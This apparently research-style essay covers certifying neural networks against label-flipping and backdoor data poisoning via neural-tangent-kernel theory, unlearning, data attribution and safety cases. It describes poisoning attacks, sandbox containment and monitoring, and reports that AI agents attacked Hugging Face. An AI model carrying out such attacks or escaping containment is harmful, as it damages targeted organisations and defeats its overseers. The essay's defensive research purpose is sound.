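Each $\alpha_i$ measures how much the classifier relies on example $i$, and $C$ is a constant chosen in advance. The $\alpha_i$ are optimal exactly when every training example meets one of these conditions:

- $y_i f(x_i)>1$ and $\alpha_i=0$
- $y_i f(x_i)=1$ and $\alpha_i$ lies anywhere between 0 and $C$
- $y_i f(x_i)<1$ and $\alpha_i=C$

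These conditions replace the whole training run. A solver can search over the attacker's changes and the $\alpha_i$ together for the combination that pushes the output on a test input furthest towards the wrong class. If that combination leaves the sign of the output unchanged, the prediction is safe. A few yes-or-no variables per example encode which condition holds, and linear inequalities express the rest. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which efficient solvers exist.

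Gosch and colleagues considered attackers who change the training inputs, and backdoor attackers, who also change the test input. Changing inputs changes the kernel, so they calculated a lower and an upper bound for each kernel entry and let each entry vary independently between its bounds. This gives the attacker more freedom than a real one would have, so the guarantee still holds but may be too pessimistic. Compared with actual attacks, the guarantee was tight for small changes and looser for large ones.

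Flipping labels doesn't change the infinite-width kernel, so Sabanayagam and colleagues could solve the label-flipping problem exactly. As a result, whenever their certificate fails, a successful attack on the infinitely wide network exists.

### Results on small graphs

Both groups of experiments used graph neural networks, which classify items such as research papers using the links between them. These tasks often have few labels, which helps because the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Gosch and colleagues certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter the inputs of every labelled item.

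Sabanayagam and colleagues studied label flips on a two-class version of the citation dataset Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers. They calculated the share of test papers that a model classifies correctly whichever one of those labels is flipped. The share was 79.1% for the most robust architecture, 52.8% for another graph network and 22.7% for a fully connected network that ignores the links.

These figures let the attacker pick a different flip for each test paper. A real attacker has to commit to one poisoned dataset, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many predictions must survive any single choice. For a standard graph convolutional network and samples of 50 test papers, the results were:

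| Labels flipped, out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions certain to survive | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |

They could not explain why the share hardly falls between three and six flips. These calculations took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

An exact certificate can also show how fragile a model is. On Citeseer, a citation dataset with six classes and 120 labels in this experiment, the same type of network was 66% accurate. Only 10.7% of its predictions were both correct and safe against one flipped label, and none were safe against two.

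### A certificate by hand

Kernel regression allows a much simpler certificate. Its prediction, $k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}y$, is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,y_i,\qquad w=\mathbf K^{-1}k(x).$$

The label weights $w_i$ depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Flipping a label between 1 and −1 therefore changes the output by exactly $2|w_i|$.

Suppose the output is 0.8 and the three largest label weights are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The prediction then has a margin of 0.8 before it changes sign.

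| Labels flipped | Largest possible change | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | none |

No two label flips in the training set can change this prediction, so the certificate covers two flips but not three. If all three of these labels currently support the prediction, flipping them moves the output to −0.1 and reverses the prediction. If one opposes the prediction, flipping it would increase the margin, and the attacker would need a different label.

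Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, used this greedy calculation to scale exact certificates up to CIFAR-10. In a support vector machine, the $\alpha_i$ usually depend on the labels, which is why the earlier method needed a solver. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that this dependence disappears if $C$ is so small that

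$$C\sum_j|K(x_i,x_j)|\le1\quad\text{for every }i.$$

No training output can then exceed 1 in size, so every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$ whatever the labels are. The classifier adds up a new image's similarities to the training images of each class and picks the class with the largest total. A small $C$ can reduce accuracy, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that performance remained competitive. They certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set. An earlier method had certified none beyond 500.

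This result is for an unusual network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer and no nonlinearity, whose inputs were features that another network had learned from unlabelled images. With $\sigma(z)=z$ and initial weights of variance 1, the one-hidden-layer formula gives an NTK of $2\,x\cdot x'$. Apart from constants, the certified model is a linear classifier on fixed features. The certificate also assumes that the unlabelled images are clean, so it offers no protection against an attacker who tampers with them.

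### When the labels change the kernel

In a network that learns features, flipping labels also changes the label weights. If they change from $w_i$ to $\tilde w_i$, and the poisoned labels are $\tilde y_i$, the output changes by

$$\sum_i w_i(\tilde y_i-y_i)+\sum_i(\tilde w_i-w_i)\,\tilde y_i.$$

The certificate bounds only the first sum. The second includes every training example, even those whose labels the attacker did not change. With 1,000 examples, a shift of 0.0002 in each label weight can change the output by 0.2, twice the margin left after two flips in the example above.

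This can reverse a prediction in the diagonal linear network that Woodworth and colleagues studied. Suppose the network trains on the inputs $(1,1,0.9)$ and $(1,-1,-0.9)$, both labelled 1, and then classifies $(1,-1,2)$. The attacker can flip only the second label.

| Starting weight | Output with clean labels | Output after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (lazy) | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 (feature learning) | 1.00 | −0.40 |

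The two networks start with the same kernel up to a constant factor, which cancels in kernel regression. This kernel gives label weights of 0.72 and 0.28, so flipping the second label should lower the output by 0.56 and leave it positive. This prediction is correct for the lazy network, but the other network learns to rely mainly on the second coordinate after the flip, and its output falls by 1.40.

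### How wide is enough for a certificate?

Gosch and colleagues bound the difference between a network's output and that of the support vector machine by a term of order $\ln n/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width of the network's narrowest layer. The bound holds with high probability, but its constant factor is unknown. Suppose an attack leaves a margin of 0.1. The bound falls below this margin at a width of about 8,000 if the constant is 1, and about 2 million if it is 10.

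Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating the more detailed version of their bound for a particular network requires working out these constants, and that NTK research has mostly ignored them. Their derivation also assumes that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, which already limits how far the network can move from its linearisation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe their certificate as asymptotically exact, so it has no guarantee at any particular width. The main experiments in all three papers applied the NTK certificates to infinitely wide networks.

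One could test a finite network by training it on the worst poisoned dataset the solver finds. If the network's prediction changed, the certificate would be wrong for that network, but if it didn't, some other poisoned dataset might still change it. With only 20 binary labels, one could retrain from the same random start on all 211 datasets with at most two flips, which would show whether the certificate holds for that start without any kernel theory.

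### Certificates that do not need the kernel regime

A voting method by Levine and Feizi protects ordinary networks against flipped training labels without assuming anything about what happens inside the networks during training. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. One flipped label can affect only one classifier. If 651 of 1,001 classifiers vote for one of two classes, that class keeps at least 501 votes after 150 labels are flipped. The split must not depend on the labels, and training must be repeatable, so that a classifier changes only if its own data change.

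The drawback is that each classifier sees little data. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves 50 labelled images per classifier. The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduced this pessimism by calculating how many flips each classifier can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, using ten parts protected the median correctly classified image against 219 flips, compared with 173 flips with 1,000 parts. The improvement relies on NTK certificates for infinitely wide classifiers, but the basic voting guarantee also holds for finite ones.

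Researchers have also tried to certify finite networks by following their training directly. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) bounds the values that the parameters can reach under any allowed attack. Features can change under this method, but uncertainty about the parameters makes the next gradient uncertain, so the bounds tend to widen with each step. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who developed a competing method, report that the bounds can become useless within a few steps, especially with more than two classes. They still used these bounds to get better voting guarantees for finite networks on CIFAR-10, as long as the number of parts wasn't too large. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) use mixed-integer programming to certify against tampered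 training data.

### Removing data with a formula

A fixed kernel also makes it easy to remove a training example's influence, which is called machine unlearning. It only requires deleting the example's row and column from the kernel matrix and solving the equations again. In the three-point example from the first section, removing the training point at $x=2$ changes the prediction at $x=3$ from 1.5 to 0, exactly what a model trained without that point would predict.

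Golatkar, Achille and Soatto applied this idea to neural networks in *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020). For a linearised network, formulas give the final weights with and without the data to be removed. They used the difference between the two to correct the trained weights, then added noise to hide information that the correction had not removed.

For an ordinary network, this correction is only approximate. If the hidden layers learned a feature from the deleted examples, a calculation with a fixed kernel treats that feature as something the network always had. Comparing the corrected network with one retrained without the examples can reveal such leftovers, but it can also miss them. The correction works better when the deleted examples were used only to fine-tune a pretrained network, because the features in the linearisation then come entirely from other data.

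### Tracing predictions to training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. One measure, the Shapley value, is the average change in performance from adding the example to training subsets of every size. Computing it for a dataset of $m$ examples would require fine-tuning separately on up to $2^m$ subsets.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, replace fine-tuning with kernel regression. They compute the empirical NTK only once, at the pretrained weights of a language model, because the kernel matrix for any subset of the data is part of the full matrix. They also sample random orderings of the data instead of going through all subsets. They report that their scores outperform other methods at tasks such as finding wrong labels. The shortcut requires the kernel to stay the same when the subset changes, which is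 plausible for tasks on which fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression.

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) relies less on the network having trained lazily. It linearises the network at the end of training, so its kernel includes the features the network has learned. It then compresses the gradients with random projections and averages the results over several trained networks.

Park and colleagues tested the scores by training new networks on random subsets of the data. They predicted each network's output on a test example by adding up the scores of the training examples in its subset, then compared the ranking of the predicted outputs with the ranking of the actual ones. By this measure, TRAK did as well with a handful of trained networks as methods that need thousands. The test doesn't depend on the kernel regime holding, because the rankings would match less well if the kernel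 described the network poorly. Direct testing can also expose a bad prediction from kernel theory, as it did when Wenger and colleagues tried the theoretical exploration rule in bandit problems.

Random subsets mainly test average behaviour. If the scores fail badly on one subset in 10,000, a test with 100 random subsets has a 99% chance of missing that subset. This may not matter to someone debugging a dataset, but an attacker would look for such a case, so a poisoning certificate needs a worst-case bound. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety work among the goals of a theory of deep learning, but they write that the emerging theory favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds.

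### Building a model to be linear

Engineers can make the kernel assumption true at any width by training the network's linearisation instead of the network. If they train it to convergence with squared loss and a ridge penalty, the hand calculation above is exact for label flips, apart from rounding errors, and so is removing examples by formula.

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues built such a system in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2021). They assumed that some core data would never have to be removed, trained an ordinary network on that data, and used the remaining data only to train a linearised model on top. Setting the linear weights to zero removes everything the system learned from the remaining data. Removing what it learned from only part of that data requires solving a quadratic problem, which is feasible even for large models.

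Linearising a network can reduce its accuracy severely when done around random weights, as it did for the lazy VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, but only slightly when done around pretrained weights. In *LQF* (2020), Achille, Golatkar and colleagues reported that linearised fine-tuning performed comparably to ordinary fine-tuning on most of the image tasks they tried, and better with little data. They needed three changes together: squared loss, a version of the ReLU with a nonzero slope for negative inputs, and an optimiser that compensates for unequal curvature. Linearised models also need more computation per prediction, because they require the original network's output and its derivative in the direction of the learned weight change.

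The linearised model will still perform worse on tasks that require new features. Its guarantees also cover only what happens after pretraining. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the damage is already in the fixed features, and a certificate for the fine-tuning labels would hold even if those features contained a backdoor.

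## How much should a derivation raise confidence that a system is safe?

A derivation should raise confidence in a system's safety only as far as its assumptions probably hold for that system. If the proof is almost certainly correct but its assumptions are doubtful, more rigour hardly helps. The NTK theorems have held up, but they don't describe most ordinary networks, mainly because their limit excludes feature learning. This was harder to see because the theory agreed with real networks on easy tasks. Safety claims often concern rare events that no benchmark can measure, so they are more vulnerable than accuracy claims to the mistake of relying on assumptions that don't hold.

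### Splitting the probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined scientific estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. They pointed out that an expert who calculates the probability of an event really gives its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The argument may be flawed, and the event could still happen in that case. The same holds for safety. If $A$ means that the argument applies, so that the derivation is correct and the system meets its assumptions, then

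$$P(\text{safe})=P(\text{safe}\mid A)\,P(A)+P(\text{safe}\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose a theorem guarantees that a system is safe if it trains lazily. An engineer is 99% sure of the proof but thinks there is only a 30% chance that it does. If the argument doesn't apply, the engineer has little other evidence and puts the chance of safety at 50%. The argument applies with probability $0.99\times0.3=0.297$, so the engineer's overall confidence that the system is safe is $0.297+0.703\times0.5$, or about 65%.

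| | Proof is correct | System trains lazily | Confidence in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 30% | 64.85% |
| With a certain proof | 100% | 30% | 65.00% |
| With better evidence of lazy training | 99% | 90% | 94.55% |

Making the proof certain would add 0.15 percentage points to the engineer's confidence that the system is safe, while raising the probability that the regime condition holds to 90% would add about 30 points. The engineer can't simply decide to raise that probability. A perfect test of the condition would have a 30% chance of raising confidence to 99.5% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 50%, and it is worth running because it would show which figure is right.

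The result also depends on the 50%. If other evidence already made the system 90% likely to be safe, the derivation would raise this only to about 93%. Learning that the argument doesn't apply can also be evidence against safety. A network that leaves the lazy regime may learn features nobody expected, and if the engineer therefore put the chance that such a network is safe at 40%, the overall confidence would be 58%.

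High confidence is much harder to reach. With the original 50%, the engineer can be 99.9% confident only if the argument has at least a 99.8% chance of applying. That chance may be realistic for a model that engineers have deliberately made linear, but it is hard to see how measurements of an ordinary network's regime could justify it.

Ord and colleagues were concerned with far smaller probabilities. In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. A more precise calculation that cut the reported risk to one in a trillion would barely change this total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a real case in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety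 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of disaster probabilities below $10^{-40}$. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics must be vastly greater than that.

Flawed arguments aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also discuss the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. A key part of the report used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The report mistakenly treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this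 after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

One might object that all these inputs are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk management commonly has to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. The comparison between proof and regime also doesn't depend on exact numbers. If $b$ is the confidence without the argument, $p$ the probability that the proof is correct and $q$ the probability that the regime condition holds, the formula becomes

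$$P(\text{safe})=b+(1-b)\,p\,q.$$

A one-point increase in $p$ adds $(1-b)q$ points, and a one-point increase in $q$ adds $(1-b)p$ points. So if both factors are equally easy to improve, improving the smaller one adds more.

### Four ways a derivation can mislead

Ord and colleagues identify three ways an argument can be flawed. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may be inadequate, or the calculations may contain a mistake. For neural networks, there is little doubt about the background theory. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers know the equations of training and can record every weight. By contrast, the arguments about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider relied partly on untested theories.

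Most of the doubt about a neural network therefore concerns the model, which can be inadequate in several ways that need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proof | The derivation contains a mathematical error | Prove the result independently or check it by computer |
| Violated condition | The theorem needs a far wider network than the real one | Measure the condition on the real system |
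| Wrong limit | The limit removes feature learning | See what the system loses as it approaches the limit |
| Wrong quantity | The theorem concerns average error, but the danger is rare behaviour | Compare the theorem's conclusion with the harm |

The gap between NTK theory and real networks did not come from a faulty proof. Several groups proved the main results by different methods, and experiments on very wide networks matched them. But a tool that relies on a proof also relies on its software, where errors can stay hidden for years. Ord and colleagues mention a standard search routine in Java with a bug that appeared only in very large lists and was found after nine years.

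A prediction can be badly wrong when a condition it depends on is violated. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. They made this error even though they understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes were high. In kernel theory, the guarantee for fast natural gradient descent similarly failed because even the very wide networks that Wenger and colleagues tested violated its condition.

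If a system violates a condition of a derivation, engineers can in principle change the system until it meets the condition. This doesn't help when the derivation uses the wrong limit, because the change removes what made the system useful. Chizat and colleagues made a wide VGG-11 lazy, but it then classified images far less accurately. Simon and colleagues conclude that the lack of feature learning in the NTK limit suggests it is "not the right one to study".

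A correct theorem about a real system can still concern the wrong quantity for judging safety. Suppose the right answers are 1 and −1, a classifier has an average squared error of 0.05, and a theory predicts this average to within 1%. If the classifier gives the opposite of the right answer on one input in a million, the average rises by about $4\times10^{-6}$, less than a hundredth of the theory's margin of error. A system that handles ten million inputs a day would fail this way about ten times a day, and the theory would still predict the average error to within about 1%.

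The NTK describes ordinary networks poorly mainly because it relies on the wrong limit. Many of its applications also violated its conditions on width or learning rate. The argument that deceptive models are likely under random sampling also measured the wrong quantity, since its evidence was about labels on small test sets and its conclusion was about a model's goals.

### Approximations and idealisations

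Philosophers of science have studied how limits can mislead. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two ways of using them. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system. An idealisation is a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target system. For example, when a stone has just started to fall through thin air, an approximation is the statement that its speed is about $gt$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time it has been falling. An idealisation is a second stone falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly $gt$.

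One can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and discarding the imaginary system, but the reverse doesn't always work. Norton shows this by stretching a sphere of radius 1 in two ways. If the sphere becomes a capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2 as it gets longer, the same as for an infinitely long cylinder. If it becomes an ellipsoid, its shape also approaches an infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. Using the cylinder's ratio for a very long ellipsoid therefore gives an error of about 15%, and making the ellipsoid longer doesn't remove it.

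A network of any finite width can behave differently from the infinite-width limit. In the model that Lewkowycz and colleagues studied, training at a large learning rate eventually leaves the kernel regime at every finite width but never leaves it at infinite width.

The shapes also illustrate a problem that remains even when a limit is well behaved. Both sequences start from the same sphere, so the sphere doesn't determine which limit to use. Similarly, a network with 512 neurons per layer can start different sequences of wider networks. The NTK scaling leads to a kernel machine, and muP leads to a network that learns features. At a single width, the two scalings differ only by constants, so the network has no "true" limit. Theorists have to check which limit describes the network well at its actual size.

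It is therefore safer to state a claim as an approximation. "This network's outputs on these inputs are within 0.05 of the kernel's" concerns a single property that someone can check, whereas "This network is effectively a kernel machine" encourages people to assume that it has every property of kernel machines. Norton notes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in a study of how blocks stack, but not of how they float. In *Infinite Idealizations*, he explains that many properties of gases and other thermal systems approach limits as the number of particles grows, so physicists can often take the limit of a property without imagining a system with infinitely many particles.

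### What agreement on easy tasks was worth

A successful test strongly supports a theory only if the test would probably have failed had the theory been wrong. On easy tasks, a kernel and a network that learns features can both do well. Suppose a network has a 95% chance of matching its kernel on handwritten digits if it trains lazily, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. A match then raises the probability of lazy training from 30% to only 34%. If the chances were 90% and 10% on a harder task, a match would raise it from 30% to 79%. In the engineer's example, confidence in safety would rise from 65% to 67% after the easy test, or to 89% after the hard one.

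These probabilities are invented, but Samarin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Widening LeNet almost closed the gap between the network and its linearisation on images of digits, but a large gap remained on small photographs. Anyone who had tested only on digits would have thought the kernel description was nearly complete.

More tests of the same kind add little, because if one dataset is easy enough for both methods, ten similar ones probably are too. Theorists also tended to choose widths and learning rates at which they expected agreement. That is a sensible way to check a theorem, and the experiments made a wrong proof unlikely and showed that results about infinite width can be accurate for networks a few thousand neurons wide. But they provided little evidence about networks with ordinary widths and learning rates on difficult tasks.

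### Did rigour predict usefulness?

Rigour was a poor guide to which results would help people build networks. The convergence theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues holds only for impossibly wide networks, while the simple counting argument behind muP has helped engineers tune large models. The formulas for kernel regression's learning curves rely on an unproved assumption, yet they match experiments closely. In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, the reviewer makes a similar point about toy models of superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons. These models use much less mathematics than the theory behind muP, but the reviewer considers them more productive than all of deep learning theory because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them.

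This comparison makes heuristics look more reliable than they are, since people tend to remember the ones that worked. The successful ones also made predictions that were easy to test. If muP had been wrong, engineers would have noticed when their large models trained badly. There is no comparable test for a heuristic argument that a model will never try to escape human control.

Rigorous results were most useful for showing what kernel theory can't explain. For example, Yang and Hu's theorem rules out the kernel limit as a description of pretraining, because pretraining works in practice. This argument needs only a correct proof and one observation. A safety guarantee goes from assumptions about a system to its behaviour, so every assumption has to hold. A theorem that is strong evidence against a theory's relevance may therefore be only weak evidence that a system is safe.

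### Can average-case theory support safety?

One goal Simon and colleagues set for a theory of deep learning is that it should be "humble", meaning solid in what it describes and explicit about what it can't. They don't promise guarantees. They point out that every branch of physics has a range in which it works, and that students learn this range along with the theory. If theorists had stated from the start which widths, learning rates and tasks the NTK applies to, fewer people would have applied it to ordinary networks.

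Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture. This may be a serious limitation for safety. A backdoor, for instance, is a handcrafted case, because an attacker designs a particular trigger that makes the model misbehave. Simon and colleagues have other uses in mind that don't require a worst-case bound, such as helping regulators describe the technology they regulate and giving firmer foundations to interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks.

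*Quick Paper Review* expresses doubt that such a theory could ever audit a model, since the theory isn't meant to explain the algorithms that a particular network has learned. This seems right for current theories of this kind. A learning-curve formula gives the average error over many possible training sets, whereas an auditor has to judge one trained model. Theory can still help auditors build tools, though. The data attribution method TRAK came out of kernel theory, and people can test its scores by retraining real networks.

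Jesse Hoogland makes a stronger case for theory in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, by comparing AI with steam engines. After a boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a British parliamentary committee recommended better iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Engineers kept raising temperatures and pressures because this made engines more efficient. Thermodynamics explained why decades later, and other theories eventually explained when mechanical systems suddenly break. Hoogland thinks that evaluations of AI models, like pressure tests, won't be enough as models become more powerful. Two models can behave identically in training and differently once people use them, so researchers need to understand how training data shape a model's internal structure.

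This is a good argument that tests of behaviour aren't enough, but it doesn't show that any particular theory can supply what they miss. Singular learning theory studies how the geometry of the loss affects which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. Hoogland acknowledges that stochastic gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning and proposes checking the theory's predictions on real networks. A close enough match between stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian learning is therefore another regime condition, with its own probability. The steam-engine story also shows the value of practical measures, since the committee could recommend safety valves without waiting for thermodynamics.

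### Proofs about behaviour and heuristic estimates

A safety guarantee could also come from proofs about a system's effects, without a theory of training, as David Dalrymple and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof wouldn't depend on whether the network had trained lazily.

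The doubt then shifts to whether the world model and the specification are right. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that models of complicated things such as human bodies are too approximate for strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the world model, so it can be inexact, but it must still include whatever actually goes wrong, which the designers of Castle Bravo had left out. Their proposal looks most promising for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, and least promising for a general assistant that can talk to anyone about anything.

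The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for something between proof and testing. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, the estimate for the average of $xy$ is the average of $x$ times the average of $y$, until an argument shows that $x$ and $y$ are correlated. New arguments can therefore overturn an estimate, but not a correct proof.

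Training a deep network correlates its weights with the activations they multiply, and the derivation of muP accounts for this. An estimate that assumed the two were independent could be wrong by a factor of 100 at width 10,000. A derivation that a system is safe may similarly miss a rare failure that depends on a correlation nobody has noticed.

ARC is at least trying to estimate the right quantity. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability that a model would produce outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations worked better than ordinary sampling, but a method that concentrated on inputs likely to trigger the rare output worked better still. They tested these methods on small transformers with precisely defined input distributions, so we don't yet know whether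 either method works for the inputs that large models receive in practice.

### Where a derivation fits in a safety case

In other industries, a derivation is usually one part of a larger argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

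The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposed safeguards cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment. For example, OpenAI recommends using models from the training run itself to attack the sandboxes that contain them, and pausing a run automatically when monitors detect dangerous behaviour. These practical measures do not require a theory of how networks learn, but they rest on assumptions, such as that the monitors will recognise dangerous behaviour.

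By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It also described several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. OpenAI said its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

Ord and colleagues give a similar reason for combining arguments. In an analysis of black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might produce, the first argument is that they would evaporate. The second is that even if they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge quickly, which seems unlikely. If both arguments fail, observations of dense stars still limit how fast such black holes could grow. The combination is stronger than any one argument because each covers cases in which the others fail.

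A second derivation raises confidence that a system is safe only if it doesn't depend on the same doubtful condition as the first. Suppose two correct derivations each guarantee safety under a condition that has a 30% chance of holding, and the chance of safety is 50% when neither guarantee applies. One derivation alone gives 65% confidence. If the conditions are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one holds, so adding the second derivation raises confidence to about 76%. If both derivations require lazy training, confidence stays at 65%.

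### Is the NTK a fair example?

Few people offered the NTK as a safety claim, but its history is still relevant because a theory-based safety claim needs the same step from a theorem about an idealised network to a conclusion about a real one. Jacot and colleagues wanted to understand training and generalisation. Later papers on poisoning certificates do concern security, but most stated that their results applied to infinitely wide networks, and many theorists were careful about the limits of their results.

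Chizat and colleagues published their doubts about lazy training in 2018, the year the NTK paper appeared, and other researchers soon measured the gap in detail. They could do this because accuracy on CIFAR-10 is easy to measure, so the quick correction may not be reassuring about predictions that are harder to test. If the theory had predicted that a model would misbehave on fewer than one input in a billion, a mistake could have gone unnoticed for years, as the flaw in the collider report did.

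A more serious objection is that one episode can't show how often theories of deep learning fail. If someone starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then sees one theory fail, their 95% credible interval for the rate still runs from about 16% to 99%. Even this is too precise, because the NTK wasn't chosen at random. People discuss it partly because of the gap between its theorems and practice. It would also be unfair to count the NTK as a plain failure, since it succeeded at describing very wide networks and kernel regression.

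The NTK's theorems are correct, several groups confirmed them and experiments agreed closely, but the theory didn't describe how most networks learn. A theory can therefore meet all these conditions and still not be safe to apply. This one case is a reason to ask for evidence about the system in question, but not to think that every future theory will fail in the same way.

### What a theory-based safety claim should state

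Anyone who claims that a system is safe because of a derivation should state the following:

- Which quantity the derivation predicts or bounds, whether it is an average or a worst case, over which inputs, and how it relates to the harm.
- Every regime condition, in a form that someone can measure, together with the values measured on the actual system at its real width, learning rate and training length.
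- How large the error can be at that size, including the constants. A bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ with an unknown constant doesn't show that any particular network is safe.
- How the limit was taken, including the ratios between width, depth, data and training time, and whether the system keeps its useful abilities as it approaches the limit.
- Which tests the theory has passed that it would probably have failed if its assumptions were wrong. If the harm is too rare to test, the theory should also predict how often milder failures occur, so that people can compare this with the record.
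- Who has checked the proof and the software independently, and whether anyone was given the job of finding a case where the claim fails.
- Which later changes would make the claim invalid until someone repeats the measurements. Further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning would usually be among them.
- How likely the system is to be safe if the argument doesn't apply, and which other safeguards would still work in that case.
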